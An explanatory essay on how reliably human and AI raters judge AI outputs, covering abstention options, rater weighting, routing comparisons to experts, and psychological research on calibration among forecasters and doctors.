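For raters only slightly better than chance, the figure is roughly 0.72 × (2p − 1)², so a rater half as far from chance gives a quarter as much information. Ding and Zhou's formula for crowd size uses the same squared distance from chance.

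A project could use these figures to compare prices. If a 60% verdict costs a dollar, a 90% verdict is the better buy below about $18. A specialist who needs half an hour to check a proof may well cost more, so cheap verdicts can make sense. But the $18 threshold is too low, because several verdicts on the same comparison partly repeat one another, and simply counting votes loses still more information. The project needs about 40 of the 60% raters for their majority to be right 90% of the time.

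The invented rater from earlier judged 100 comparisons, getting 38 of 40 right within their field and 32 of 60 right outside it. If the project stores all 100 verdicts without distinguishing them, it has to treat each one as 70% reliable, and together they provide about 12 bits of information. If the rater abstains outside their field, the remaining 40 verdicts provide 28.5 bits. If the rater answers everything but marks the 60 doubtful verdicts, the total is 28.7 bits.

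So the doubtful verdicts add less than 1% of the total information, but mixing them in unmarked loses more than half of it. Most of the gain comes from knowing which verdicts are doubtful. Raters can show this either by abstaining or by marking low confidence, though only abstaining saves them the time of judging the 60 items.

Something similar happened when AI models did the rating. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model labelled comparisons and a larger one learned from the labels. With one pair of models, training on the 30% of labels that the small model was most confident about gave 71.3% accuracy, against 63.2% with all the labels. With another pair, accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 67.7%. A language model's confidence may be a better or worse guide than a person's, but the result shows that adding low-confidence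 labels can reduce accuracy.

### When errors cancel and when they add up

Suppose that 70% of raters understand a question and pick the better answer nine times out of ten, while the other 30% guess at random. The better answer still gets 78% of the votes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.27, so the reward model learns the right order but a weaker preference. The better answer keeps its majority on average however many random guessers join. This is the strongest argument for collecting every rating, and it holds as long as people who don't know the answer guess at random.

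If a confident tone instead leads 80% of the uninformed raters to pick the worse answer, the better answer's share drops to 69%. If uninformed raters also make up 60% of the crowd rather than 30%, that share drops to 48% and the worse answer wins. Recruiting more raters from the same crowd then only makes the wrong result look more certain.

A project can't spot this from its raters' average accuracy. Suppose raters are right 75% of the time on seven comparisons out of ten, but only 25% of the time on the other three, where a polished mistake fools most of them. Their average is 60%. If forty raters were each right 60% of the time on every comparison and made independent errors, their majority would be right 90% of the time. With the raters described here, a majority of forty would be right on almost all of the seven and wrong on almost all of the three. It would be right 70% of the time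 overall, and doubling the panel would barely change that. In the information formula, a verdict that is right 25% of the time carries as much information as one that is right 75% of the time, but a project can use it only if it knows to reverse it.

The less consistent raters in PluriHarms also tended to skew their ratings in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that collecting more ratings may not remove errors that depend on conditions such as wording.

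### What surveys show about "don't know"

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether a "don't know" option removes empty answers or gives people an excuse not to think. The most influential evidence for the second view comes from *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002), which analysed nine experiments in three household surveys conducted face to face or by telephone around 1990. If the option removed empty answers, the remaining answers should have been better, but Krosnick and colleagues found no such improvement. They concluded that the option encourages satisficing, which means giving an answer just good enough to get past the question. Many survey organisations still leave the option out for this reason.

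People with the least education were most drawn to the option. This fits the satisficing explanation, but also the simpler one that these people more often had no opinion to report.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tried to separate the two explanations with a preregistered online experiment. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and gave a random half of them a "don't know" option. The other half knew they could skip questions but did so only 10 times out of 19,240. People with the option declined to answer 15% of the time overall and 38.5% of the time on the estate tax, so a visible option evidently leads people to abstain far more often than general permission to skip.

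People who had the option and still gave an opinion were more confident in it, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. This makes sense if the option removes people who are unsure, whereas satisficing gives no obvious reason to expect it. But across the eight questions pooled, the balance of opinion among those who answered shifted by only one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

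The clearest effects were among the 18% of people who knew least about politics. Without the option, they split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax. With it, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax, a change of about ten points, while the views of well-informed people hardly changed. This is what one would expect if uninformed people guess at random when they have to answer. But on three of the eight questions, the uninformed group showed no such shift. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that people may have settled for an answer that seemed good enough there, or relied on whatever consideration came to mind. The second possibility matters more for AI ratings, because considerations that come easily to mind can shift many people's ratings in the same direction.

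Both studies asked for opinions, so nobody could check whether a "don't know" concealed a right answer, as they can with factual questions. In *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, researchers asked people who had said "don't know" for their best guess. The guesses were statistically no better than chance, so by the earlier calculation they were worth nothing. *“Don’t Know” Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (2015) likewise disputes the idea that such responses hide much knowledge. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* estimates from several earlier studies that only about 3% of people who know a fact mark "don't know" when that option is offered.

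Paid raters may be different. Unlike people on other platforms, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk do seem to answer "don't know" when they have some knowledge, apparently because they have learned from attention checks and similar controls to avoid errors. Losing a bonus after one mistake could have the same effect. Comparing two answers also differs from recalling a fact, since someone who can't name the right drug dose may still notice that one answer contradicts itself. A rater who wants to decline might therefore do better than chance if pressed to choose.

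### Raters who overused a flag

The best-known example of an opt-out going wrong in AI feedback comes from OpenAI's *WebGPT*. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to search the web and answer questions with references, and asked contractors to compare pairs of answers, which took about ten minutes per pair. Before comparing answers, contractors were to flag any question that made no sense or should not be answered, and a flag ended the task. Towards the end of the project, the team removed the flags because it felt that contractors were overusing them.

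OpenAI paid these contractors by the hour, so they would not have earned more by finishing sooner. That suggests removing the financial reward for skipping isn't enough to prevent overuse. But the flag was a judgement about the question, and contractors had no button for reporting that they couldn't judge the answers. Nakano and colleagues don't say how often contractors used the flag or how many flags were unjustified. Some contractors may have flagged questions that were merely beyond them, because the form gave them no other way to skip those questions.

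The team also made judging easier. Contractors did not have to research whether an answer was true, only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. This puts fewer of them out of their depth, so it is more reasonable to collect every rating. But they still have to decide which references are reliable, and a false claim with a respectable-looking source may pass.

### Weighting instead of abstaining

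A project can also collect every verdict and give the doubtful ones less weight. Suppose three generalists who are each right 60% of the time prefer A, and a specialist who is right 90% of the time prefers B. A wins a simple vote three to one. If the errors are independent, each generalist multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the specialist divides them by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds are then 1.5³/9 = 0.375, so A has a 27% chance of being better. Six such generalists would have to prefer A to outweigh the specialist.

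In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks whether this kind of weighting could improve training. A developer could give less weight to verdicts that a rater felt unsure about, or to all verdicts from raters whose confidence is poorly calibrated. AISI also suggests pooling the confidence-weighted verdicts of several raters. It presents these as open questions and identifies systematic human error as the underlying problem.

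Calibration may be the wrong basis for weighting whole raters. It would favour rater A from the first section over rater B, even though only B's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Weighting raters by unchecked confidence is even riskier. In the example above, a rater who claimed to be 90% accurate but was only 60% accurate would have more influence than five ordinary raters combined.

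Another approach, used in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), is to estimate reliability from the votes themselves. The method estimates the right verdict on each comparison, uses those verdicts to estimate how often each rater is right, uses the raters' estimated accuracy to improve the verdicts, and repeats until the estimates settle. It then scores how far the more reliable raters agree on each comparison, with the same formula used for the information in a verdict. A unanimous vote scores 1, a three-to-two vote among equally reliable raters scores 0.03, and an even split scores 0.

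The score determines how much the comparison counts in training, but Huang and colleagues scale it so that an evenly split comparison still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one. They do remove comparisons that the method estimates to be ties. They report that the approach outperformed standard training methods.

The method's weakness is that it estimates each rater's reliability by comparing raters with one another. If most of them accept the same polished mistake, it will tend to rate them as reliable and the specialist who disagreed as unreliable. In general, agreement is poor evidence of accuracy. In WebGPT, contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. If their errors were independent and equally common, each would be right about 84% of the time, but if they shared some mistakes, they could have agreed just as often with lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues also give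 each rater a single score for all subjects, so a cardiologist's vote on quantum field theory would count as much as one on heart disease.

Even with ideal weights, the project could not determine which answer is better when nobody on the panel knows. The weights would only limit the damage from a bad verdict, and someone would still have to send the item to a person who could judge it.

### When a non-expert's verdict is the right one

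The argument so far assumes that each comparison has a right answer and that raters are trying to find it. Coyne points out that developers ask raters to do several different jobs, often without saying which. Under what Coyne calls the *extension* model, raters apply the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. Under the *evidence* model, raters provide independent evidence about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Under the *authority* model, a representative group of raters has some right to decide how the system should behave, somewhat like a small legislature.

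The meaning of "out of one's depth" depends on the job. The examples below are Coyne's, and the last column follows from the distinction.

| Job | Example | What would disqualify a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Not knowing what the developer wants |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | Lacking the relevant knowledge |
| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat a swear word from a song? | Not knowing or belonging to the community |
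| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | Very little, if they understand the question |

Coyne recommends choosing raters for the dosage question by their expertise and says a project may exclude people who lack it. A history teacher's rating of that question is of little use, and it is harmful if a confident tone misleads most history teachers. The teacher's view on the election question counts as much as a pharmacist's.

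Under the extension model, escalating means asking the developer, who is better placed to judge. OpenAI worked this way on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human comparisons. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

Abstention can do harm under the authority model, because the group's right to decide comes from being representative and some people abstain more than others. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, offering a "don't know" option raised non-answers by over 20 percentage points among the people who knew least about politics and by about 10 among those who knew most. If raters behaved the same way, a skip button would give better-informed raters more influence, even on questions where their knowledge gave them no greater right to decide.

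People can still lack an opinion on a question of values. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Such a rater should be free to say they have no settled view, but an expert could not supply one for them.

Many comparisons combine several of these jobs, and Coyne recommends giving each job its own raters and instructions. Harm ratings are a good candidate for this. A reactor engineer can estimate how much damage a piece of technical text would help someone do, and people with no knowledge of engineering can then use that estimate to judge whether an assistant should provide the text.

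## The case for letting the system decide who judges what

A project could also measure how well each rater judges each kind of item and have software assign the work accordingly, so that raters don't have to decide whether to decline. Supporters of this approach argue that people are poor judges of their own competence, so a rater's decision to decline is a bad guide to who should judge an item.

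Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, tested this with 100 photographs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose one of ten labels for each photograph. Those who had to answer every time were right on 71.7%, and an image-recognition program was right on 77%. Another group of workers could hand any photograph to the program. They knew how accurate it was, and they earned 5 cents for each right answer, whether it was theirs or the program's. Their accuracy was 74.0%, lower than if they had handed over every photograph.

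The researchers then reversed the roles. The program kept a photograph if its estimated chance of being right was at least 71.7%, the workers' average, and otherwise passed it to a worker. Accuracy rose to 87.0%. In both setups, the only information available about the other side was its average accuracy, so the improvement seems to have come from the program being better than the workers at estimating which photographs it was likely to get wrong.

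Workers handed over harder photographs more often, but among photographs that fewer than 70% of people got right, difficulty made no visible difference to how often they did so. In a second experiment, the program automatically took every photograph unless the worker reported the highest of four levels of certainty. This raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with letting workers choose what to hand over, but the result was still not significantly better than the program working alone.

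However, the workers were more accurate when they were more certain. On the photographs they kept, they were right 43% of the time at the lowest level of certainty, and 52%, 68% and 87% of the time at the next three. The experiments are good evidence against leaving the whole decision to people, but weaker evidence for ignoring how certain people say they are.

### How a router chooses a judge

A router is software that assigns each item to a judge. To build one, a project first collects verdicts from each kind of judge on items with known answers. It then trains a model to predict, from features such as an item's subject and length, how likely each judge is to be right. For every new item, the router combines these predictions with the judges' prices and picks the judge with the lowest expected loss:

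expected loss = L × (1 − p) + c

As before, L is the loss from a wrong verdict and p is the chance of being right, but c is now the judge's fee. Suppose L is again 10, and the fees are 0.2 for a crowd rater, 0.1 for an AI rater and 2 for an expert. The table gives each judge's chance of being right on three invented comparisons, followed by the expected loss.

| Comparison | Crowd rater | AI rater | Expert | Sent to |
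|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two explanations of how aspirin works | 60%, 4.2 | 90%, 1.1 | 95%, 2.5 | AI rater |
| Two answers about a rare drug interaction | 50%, 5.2 | 65%, 3.6 | 95%, 2.5 | Expert |
| Two messages of condolence | 85%, 1.7 | 75%, 2.6 | 85%, 3.5 | Crowd rater |

The expert is the most accurate judge of the aspirin explanations, but not by enough to justify the fee.

Researchers call this general problem learning to defer. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) traces it to work in 2018 on software that could hand cases to a single expert. A formulation from 2020 treats "ask the expert" as one more answer the software can choose. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes the version for several experts, who may be people or other models. Software that sorts messages into three categories and can call on two experts would choose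 among five options. In this one-stage design, the software learns to answer and to defer at the same time. In a two-stage design, developers first train the software to answer and then add a router that assigns cases, which suits a project that already has an AI rater.

Routing by cost doesn't always lead to more human review. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies it to content moderation, using a separate model to estimate the chance that an AI moderator's verdict is right. In its experiments, a human review cost about 64% as much as an uncaught mistake. At that cost, even a review that was always correct would be worthwhile only when the AI's chance of being right was below 36%.

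### When teachers differ in skill

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, applied this thinking to reward learning. The expertise problem, as they define it, is that the reliability of a comparison depends on both the teacher who made it and how well the teacher knows that part of the task. They add a number for this, β, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

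When β is zero, the teacher chooses between the outputs at random, however large the gap between them. A β of one gives the standard formula, and a β of three makes every gap count three times as much. A cardiologist might have a β of three on questions about the heart and close to zero on quantum field theory.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman trained software to balance a pole on a cart and to make a simulated figure walk, using comparisons from four simulated teachers with different specialisms. Choosing the most reliable teacher for each comparison, instead of a random one, raised the average final score from 396 to 756 on the first task and from 259 to 890 on the second. The first result is noisy because it comes from five runs that varied widely. Some comparisons fell between specialisms, so no teacher could judge them well. The main limitation is that the software was given every teacher's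 exact β, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman say would not be feasible with real people. The scores therefore suggest how much a project might gain from perfect routing, but they don't measure the gain from a router that has to estimate people's skills.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that the most reliable teacher isn't always the most informative one to ask. A perfect teacher always picks the better output, whether the gap in reward is 0.2 or 2. A teacher with a β of one picks it 55% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so how often this teacher makes mistakes reveals how large the gap is. But that works only if mistakes are more common on close calls. A history teacher who is swayed by a confident tone can pick the worse of two medical answers even when the gap is large, so this finding is not a reason to ask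 history teachers about medicine.

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) let the software decide when to ask as well as whom. In their main simulation, it recommended AI conferences to a student and could consult three professors, of whom one answered at random, one was barely better and one was almost always right. Software that could choose its professor learned the student's interests much more accurately than software that got a professor at random, which typically failed to identify the best conference. Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate a teacher's reliability from past comparisons, but they give each teacher the same β for every subject and assume that all teachers want the same thing. On questions of values, where people have a right to disagree, a router that favored teachers who agree with the others would exclude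 minority views.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing on real AI outputs. Raters judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users were accurate, and they could search the web. The team recruited them from Prolific and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer.

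The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, dropped the badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority, so if 30 out of 40 agreed, the confidence was 75%.

The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 human raters were right 75.1% of the time individually, and a majority vote among them was right on 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%). The AI was therefore the better choice if one kind of judge had to rate everything. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The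 gain is small because an extra 10.8 points on 280 sentences is only about 30 more right answers.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, so the result is probably slightly inflated. However, a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, and the 62% threshold worked again with new human ratings in a later round.

They next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 raters each, got either no help or some version of the AI's output. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

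| What raters saw | All 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure can be calculated from the others in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were very accurate when the AI was right, but they accepted many of its mistakes. Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Search results alone and pairs of opposing arguments made no significant difference; raters may have ignored the arguments because there was so much text. A bonus equal to the hourly rate for reaching 80% accuracy didn't significantly improve overall accuracy either, with or without help, so lack of effort was probably not the main problem.

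In a follow-up with 264 raters, a majority vote among people who saw the quotations was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining their verdicts with the AI's raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. But practice may explain much of the improvement, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. Individual raters in the follow-up were right 75.1% of the time on these sentences, and raters without any help reached 74.1% in a later round.

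In that later round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Routing still helped, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%. These results therefore support routing more strongly than any particular form of help.

The experiment routed sentences only between the AI and crowd raters. In *Scalable Oversight*, an earlier talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) described the AI as better than these raters but worse than expert fact-checkers. A developer with access to experts could send the 280 sentences to them instead, and would probably gain more.

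### Routing comparisons between people and AI

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, routed comparisons of the kind developers use to train reward models. A language model, GPT-4o, first labelled every comparison, and the team trained a reward model on the labels. A reward model learns patterns that hold across most of its training data, so a label that breaks the pattern stands out. The software then treated the comparisons in three ways:

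- If the reward model strongly agreed with a label, the software kept it.
- If the reward model strongly disagreed, the software reversed the label.
- People labelled a selection of the comparisons on which the reward model disagreed less strongly or had little to go on.

The team trained a new reward model on the improved labels, counting each human label several times, and repeated the process.

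On the comparisons Anthropic had collected for its 2022 assistant, agreement with human labels rose from 74.7% to 89.6% after people had labelled only 6% of the data. On a set of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% labelled. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen comparisons helped far less, and repeating the process without new human labels barely helped. An AI judge rated language models trained on the routed labels slightly better than models trained only on human labels. Xu and colleagues suggest that their method removed some of the noise in the human data.

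These results show that a project can reproduce human preferences with far fewer human labels. The study measured accuracy as agreement with people, who may share a mistake, so it doesn't establish that the preferences were right. The method also sends difficult comparisons to people in general rather than to someone who knows the subject.

### Errors the router misses

A router can only pass on an item if some signal marks it as difficult. In the DeepMind study, the AI rater made about 236 errors, about 111 of them in the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 or so were in sentences on which the AI was confident, so nobody checked them. Sending all the confident sentences to the crowd would have added errors, since the AI was right on about 92% of them and people did less well.

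A router's confidence may be least reliable on unfamiliar items, where the project most needs it. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked an OpenAI model to predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions and to state its confidence out of 100. Its confidence averaged 91 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when the description said only that the die was weighted. The two sets of predictions were about equally inaccurate, and passing the low-confidence ones on did no better than choosing at random.

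Agreement between repeated runs worked much better in the DeepMind team's study, but repeated runs can make the same mistake. Escalating to a stronger AI doesn't always help either. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) has a cheap AI judge pass uncertain decisions to a more capable one, but every language model tested was close to chance, and still confident, when judging prose with no reference text to check it against.

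Escalating items when an AI rater has low confidence can also send experts the wrong ones. The AI may be unsure because it lacks knowledge that an expert has, or because well-informed people disagree, in which case another expert won't settle the matter. Lail built a statistical model to separate these two kinds of uncertainty and tested it on 3,113 pairs of sentences that 100 people had each labelled. When only a tenth of the items could go to people, choosing them by the AI's estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by its total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels so far worked about as well.

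Human skill is hard to measure too. If a rater gets 14 out of 20 cardiology gold items right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. A router that estimates accuracy separately for ten subjects would need hundreds of gold items per rater. The estimates also go out of date because raters can improve with practice, as the DeepMind raters did.

Random checks can reveal some of what the router misses. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a system in which a cheap AI judge scores everything and a stronger one rechecks a sample. The share rechecked never falls below a fixed minimum and rises as evidence of a problem builds up. That share doesn't depend on the cheap judge's scores, because that judge can't detect the problem. A project could use experts to recheck a sample in the same way. Rechecking 5% of the DeepMind AI's confident sentences would have caught only about six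 of the 125 errors, but that would have been enough to show that there were errors.

### Using the rater's doubts in the router

Raters sometimes have information that the router lacks. The invented rater from earlier gets 38 out of 40 comparisons right within their field and 32 out of 60 outside it. Suppose the field is cardiology, but the router's only label for all 100 comparisons is "medicine". The rater's accuracy under that label is 70%, below the 75% cut-off from the escalation example, so the router sends everything to an expert. The project gets a better result if the rater sees the comparisons first and escalates the 60 outside their field.

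| Policy for the 100 comparisons | Fees | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater judges everything | 20 | 300 | 320 |
| The router sends everything to an expert | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| The rater judges 40 and escalates 60 | 140 | 50 | 190 |

The router is still needed for raters who are confident and wrong. If a rater has a poor record on tax law, the router should send tax items to an expert whether or not the rater asks. A combined system would therefore let either the rater or the router escalate an item.

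The router also has to learn how informative each rater's escalations are. A project could ask raters for their best guess on some of the gold items they escalate, then compare the accuracy of those guesses with that of the verdicts they were willing to give. If a rater's guesses are right as often as their verdicts, their escalations contain no information about difficulty, and the router should rely on its own estimate. If the guesses are much less accurate, an escalation is a good reason to send the item on, even when the router predicted that the rater would get it right.

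The DeepMind study collected some of the data such a system would need but didn't use it for routing. Raters stated their confidence in each verdict on a four-point scale, which the team left out of its analysis. They could also skip a sentence or choose "Can't confidently assess", though the instructions asked them to try not to, and the team counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. That makes sense for measuring accuracy, but it treats a rater who admits to being out of their depth the same as one who is confidently wrong. A router could use that admission to send the sentence to a trained fact-checker. If several raters escalated similar sentences that the router had marked as easy, that would also warn the project that the router's estimates were wrong, before anyone had established the right answers.

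## Do raters and experts know when they are wrong?

Each of these policies relies on an assumption about how closely people's confidence tracks their accuracy. If it tracks closely, raters who abstain when they are unsure will catch most of their own errors. If it hardly tracks at all, their doubts won't help find the errors, and the project needs software or an expert to do it. Psychologists have measured this for decades in students, doctors and weather forecasters, but rarely in people who rate AI outputs, so much of the answer has to come from studies of people doing other kinds of work.

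### How to measure self-knowledge

To draw a calibration curve, researchers ask someone many questions with known answers and record how confident the person is in each reply. They group the replies by confidence, such as all those given at 60% to 69%, and plot the share of correct replies in each group against confidence. A perfectly calibrated person's points lie on a diagonal line, and an overconfident person's points fall below it.

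Plotting a calibration curve takes a lot of data. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes simulations of a person who says 80% when they should say 70%, and 20% when they should say 35%. On a test of 100 questions, this person can have up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated. A project with 20 gold items per rater might have enough data for a useful curve for its whole workforce, but not for any one rater.

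A common summary is the average squared error, which counts a right reply as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and squares the gap between that number and the stated confidence. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into three parts:

average squared error = c(1 − c) + M − R

Here c is the share of all replies that were right. M, for miscalibration, is the average squared difference between each confidence level and the share of replies at that level that were right. R, for resolution, is the average squared difference between that share and c. A lower total is better.

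Abstention depends on resolution, but the total score can hide poor resolution. Rater A from the first section scores 0.21 and rater B scores 0.22, so the total slightly favours A, even though A's confidence is no guide to when to abstain. Miscalibration is also easier to repair than poor resolution. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, note that developers can often correct an AI model's calibration afterwards, whereas better sensitivity usually requires changes to the model or its training. A project could adjust a rater's stated confidence to match their results, but it can't add a distinction that the rater never made.

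The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It does not measure calibration. The curve plots the share of right verdicts that pass a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong ones that pass, as the cut-off falls. Rater A's confidence is no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, which gives an AUC of 0.5, while rater B's separates them perfectly, for an AUC of 1. The third rater, who judged items both inside and outside their field, has an AUC of 0.74.

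AUC tends to rise with skill, a problem that meta-d′ corrects for. In the standard model behind d′, a person with a d′ of 1 who chooses between two equally likely answers is right 69% of the time, and their AUC can't exceed about 0.66 even if they use everything they know. A person with a d′ of 2 is right 84% of the time and can reach about 0.80. At these limits, the second person would look more self-aware, although the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is one for both. Servajean and Servajean mention an exception to the ceiling, which is that people sometimes take in more information between answering and rating their confidence.

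Someone who is right half the time has a ceiling of 0.5. A history teacher guessing at cardiology questions can't know which guesses are right, but can still know that all of them are guesses, which is enough to abstain.

### The hard-easy effect

When questions get harder, people's confidence falls much less than their accuracy. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff ran 16 experiments, or parts of experiments, in which people chose between two answers and gave a confidence between 50% and 100%. Average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two had a correlation of 0.91, so people did notice difficulty. Because they adjusted too little for it, they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Overconfidence tends to give way to underconfidence at around 75% accuracy.

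*The Effects of Gender and Instructions* reports that on moderately difficult questions, people who say they are 90% sure are typically right only 75% of the time. With the costs in the earlier escalation example, such a rater's accuracy would be exactly at the cut-off, but the rater would believe it was well above.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found no sign of calibration in two tasks that were close to impossible. People who judged whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a sketch were right 53% of the time, and people who used charts to predict whether a stock would be up or down three weeks later were right 47% of the time. Average confidence never fell below 65% in any of the 16 experiments, so people evidently don't always say when they are guessing.

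A little knowledge improved both accuracy and calibration. Two groups studied ten handwriting samples, then judged whether a European or an American had written each of ten new ones. The group whose study samples were labeled with the right answers got 71% right, against 51% for the other group, and was much better calibrated.

Some of the effect may come from the method. On a scale that starts at 50%, a person who is guessing can only err upwards. If they say 50% half the time and 60% the other half, they are overconfident by five points on average. Researchers who select hard questions by what people got wrong will also pick some ordinary questions on which those people were unlucky. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff took 50 hard and 50 easy questions from an earlier test and gave them to two new groups, of 48 and 45 people. The curves looked essentially the same as before, so bad luck is unlikely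 to explain much of the effect.

They also tested whether experts have a better sense of their limits within their own subject. Graduate students in psychology answered 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge. They happened to get 76% right on both sets, and their calibration was also the same. This suggests that experts are better calibrated mainly because fewer questions in their field are hard for them. An expert who receives an escalated comparison at the edge of their knowledge may be no better at recognizing their limits than the rater who sent it.

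Not every result fits this pattern. In 1972, before President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, 150 Israeli students estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. They had no experience of giving probabilities and no expertise in foreign affairs, yet their 1,921 estimates closely matched how often the outcomes happened, which Lichtenstein and colleagues could not explain.

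### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the usual example of people who know how sure to be. The US weather service began including rain probabilities in its public forecasts nationwide in 1965. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that, in forecasts made between April 1967 and March 1968, the stated chance of rain differed from how often it rained by an average of only 3 percentage points for the first period ahead and 5 points for the third. Each comparison used more than 16,800 forecasts. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, also concluded that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature.

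Forecasters have not always done this well. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City overstated the chance of rain at most probability levels. So did forecasters in Seattle and in Great Falls, Montana, in an experiment that Murphy and Winkler published in 1974, possibly because people complain less about carrying an umbrella unnecessarily than about getting wet. Murphy attributed the better national results to forecasters' growing experience with probabilities and to the figures coming from their real work rather than from experiments.

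The umbrella explanation may also apply to raters. If a project penalizes wrong verdicts but not skips, raters have a reason to report less confidence than they feel, so their stated confidence will partly reflect the penalties.

### Doctors who could ask for help

Doctors are a closer comparison, because they can pass a case on. A 2013 study by Ashley Meyer and colleagues comes close to a direct test of escalation. They gave 118 general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. One easier case, described in CRICO's patient-safety podcast *Bold and Wrong*, was about a 60-year-old man with cramping abdominal pain, anaemia, weight loss and a positive test for hidden blood. One harder case was about a 68-year-old man with fever, fatigue, joint pain and sore shoulders.

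The doctors saw each case in four steps: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and finally the results that settled the diagnosis. After each step, they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence out of 10. Before seeing the final results, they also said what else they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion, informal advice from a colleague, a referral or reference material. HealthDay's *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013) reports the main findings.

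| | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Average confidence out of 10 | 7.2 | 6.4 |

The doctors' accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points from the easier cases to the harder ones, but their confidence fell by less than one point out of ten. If a confidence rating of 6.4 out of 10 means a 64% chance of being right, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

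The doctors asked for reference material more often on the harder cases, which is some sign that they noticed the difficulty. But CRICO reports that they generally did not seek more tests or consultations, and that the more confident they were, the fewer tests they requested. Hardeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that "when physicians most needed help, they actually didn't seek it out". Meyer and Singh (2016), in *Calibrating how doctors think and seek information to minimise errors in diagnosis*, recall that the doctors also tended to stay overconfident and keep their diagnoses as further results came in.

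The study's weakness is that it had only two hard cases. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn against putting a few questions to many people, because some questions are deceptive, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Most people who get this wrong have a good reason to feel sure, and perfect calibration is impossible on such questions. Both hard cases may have been deceptive too, since 94% of the diagnoses on them were wrong. The study is good evidence that doctors can miss the signs that they are wrong when a case misleads them, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary practice.

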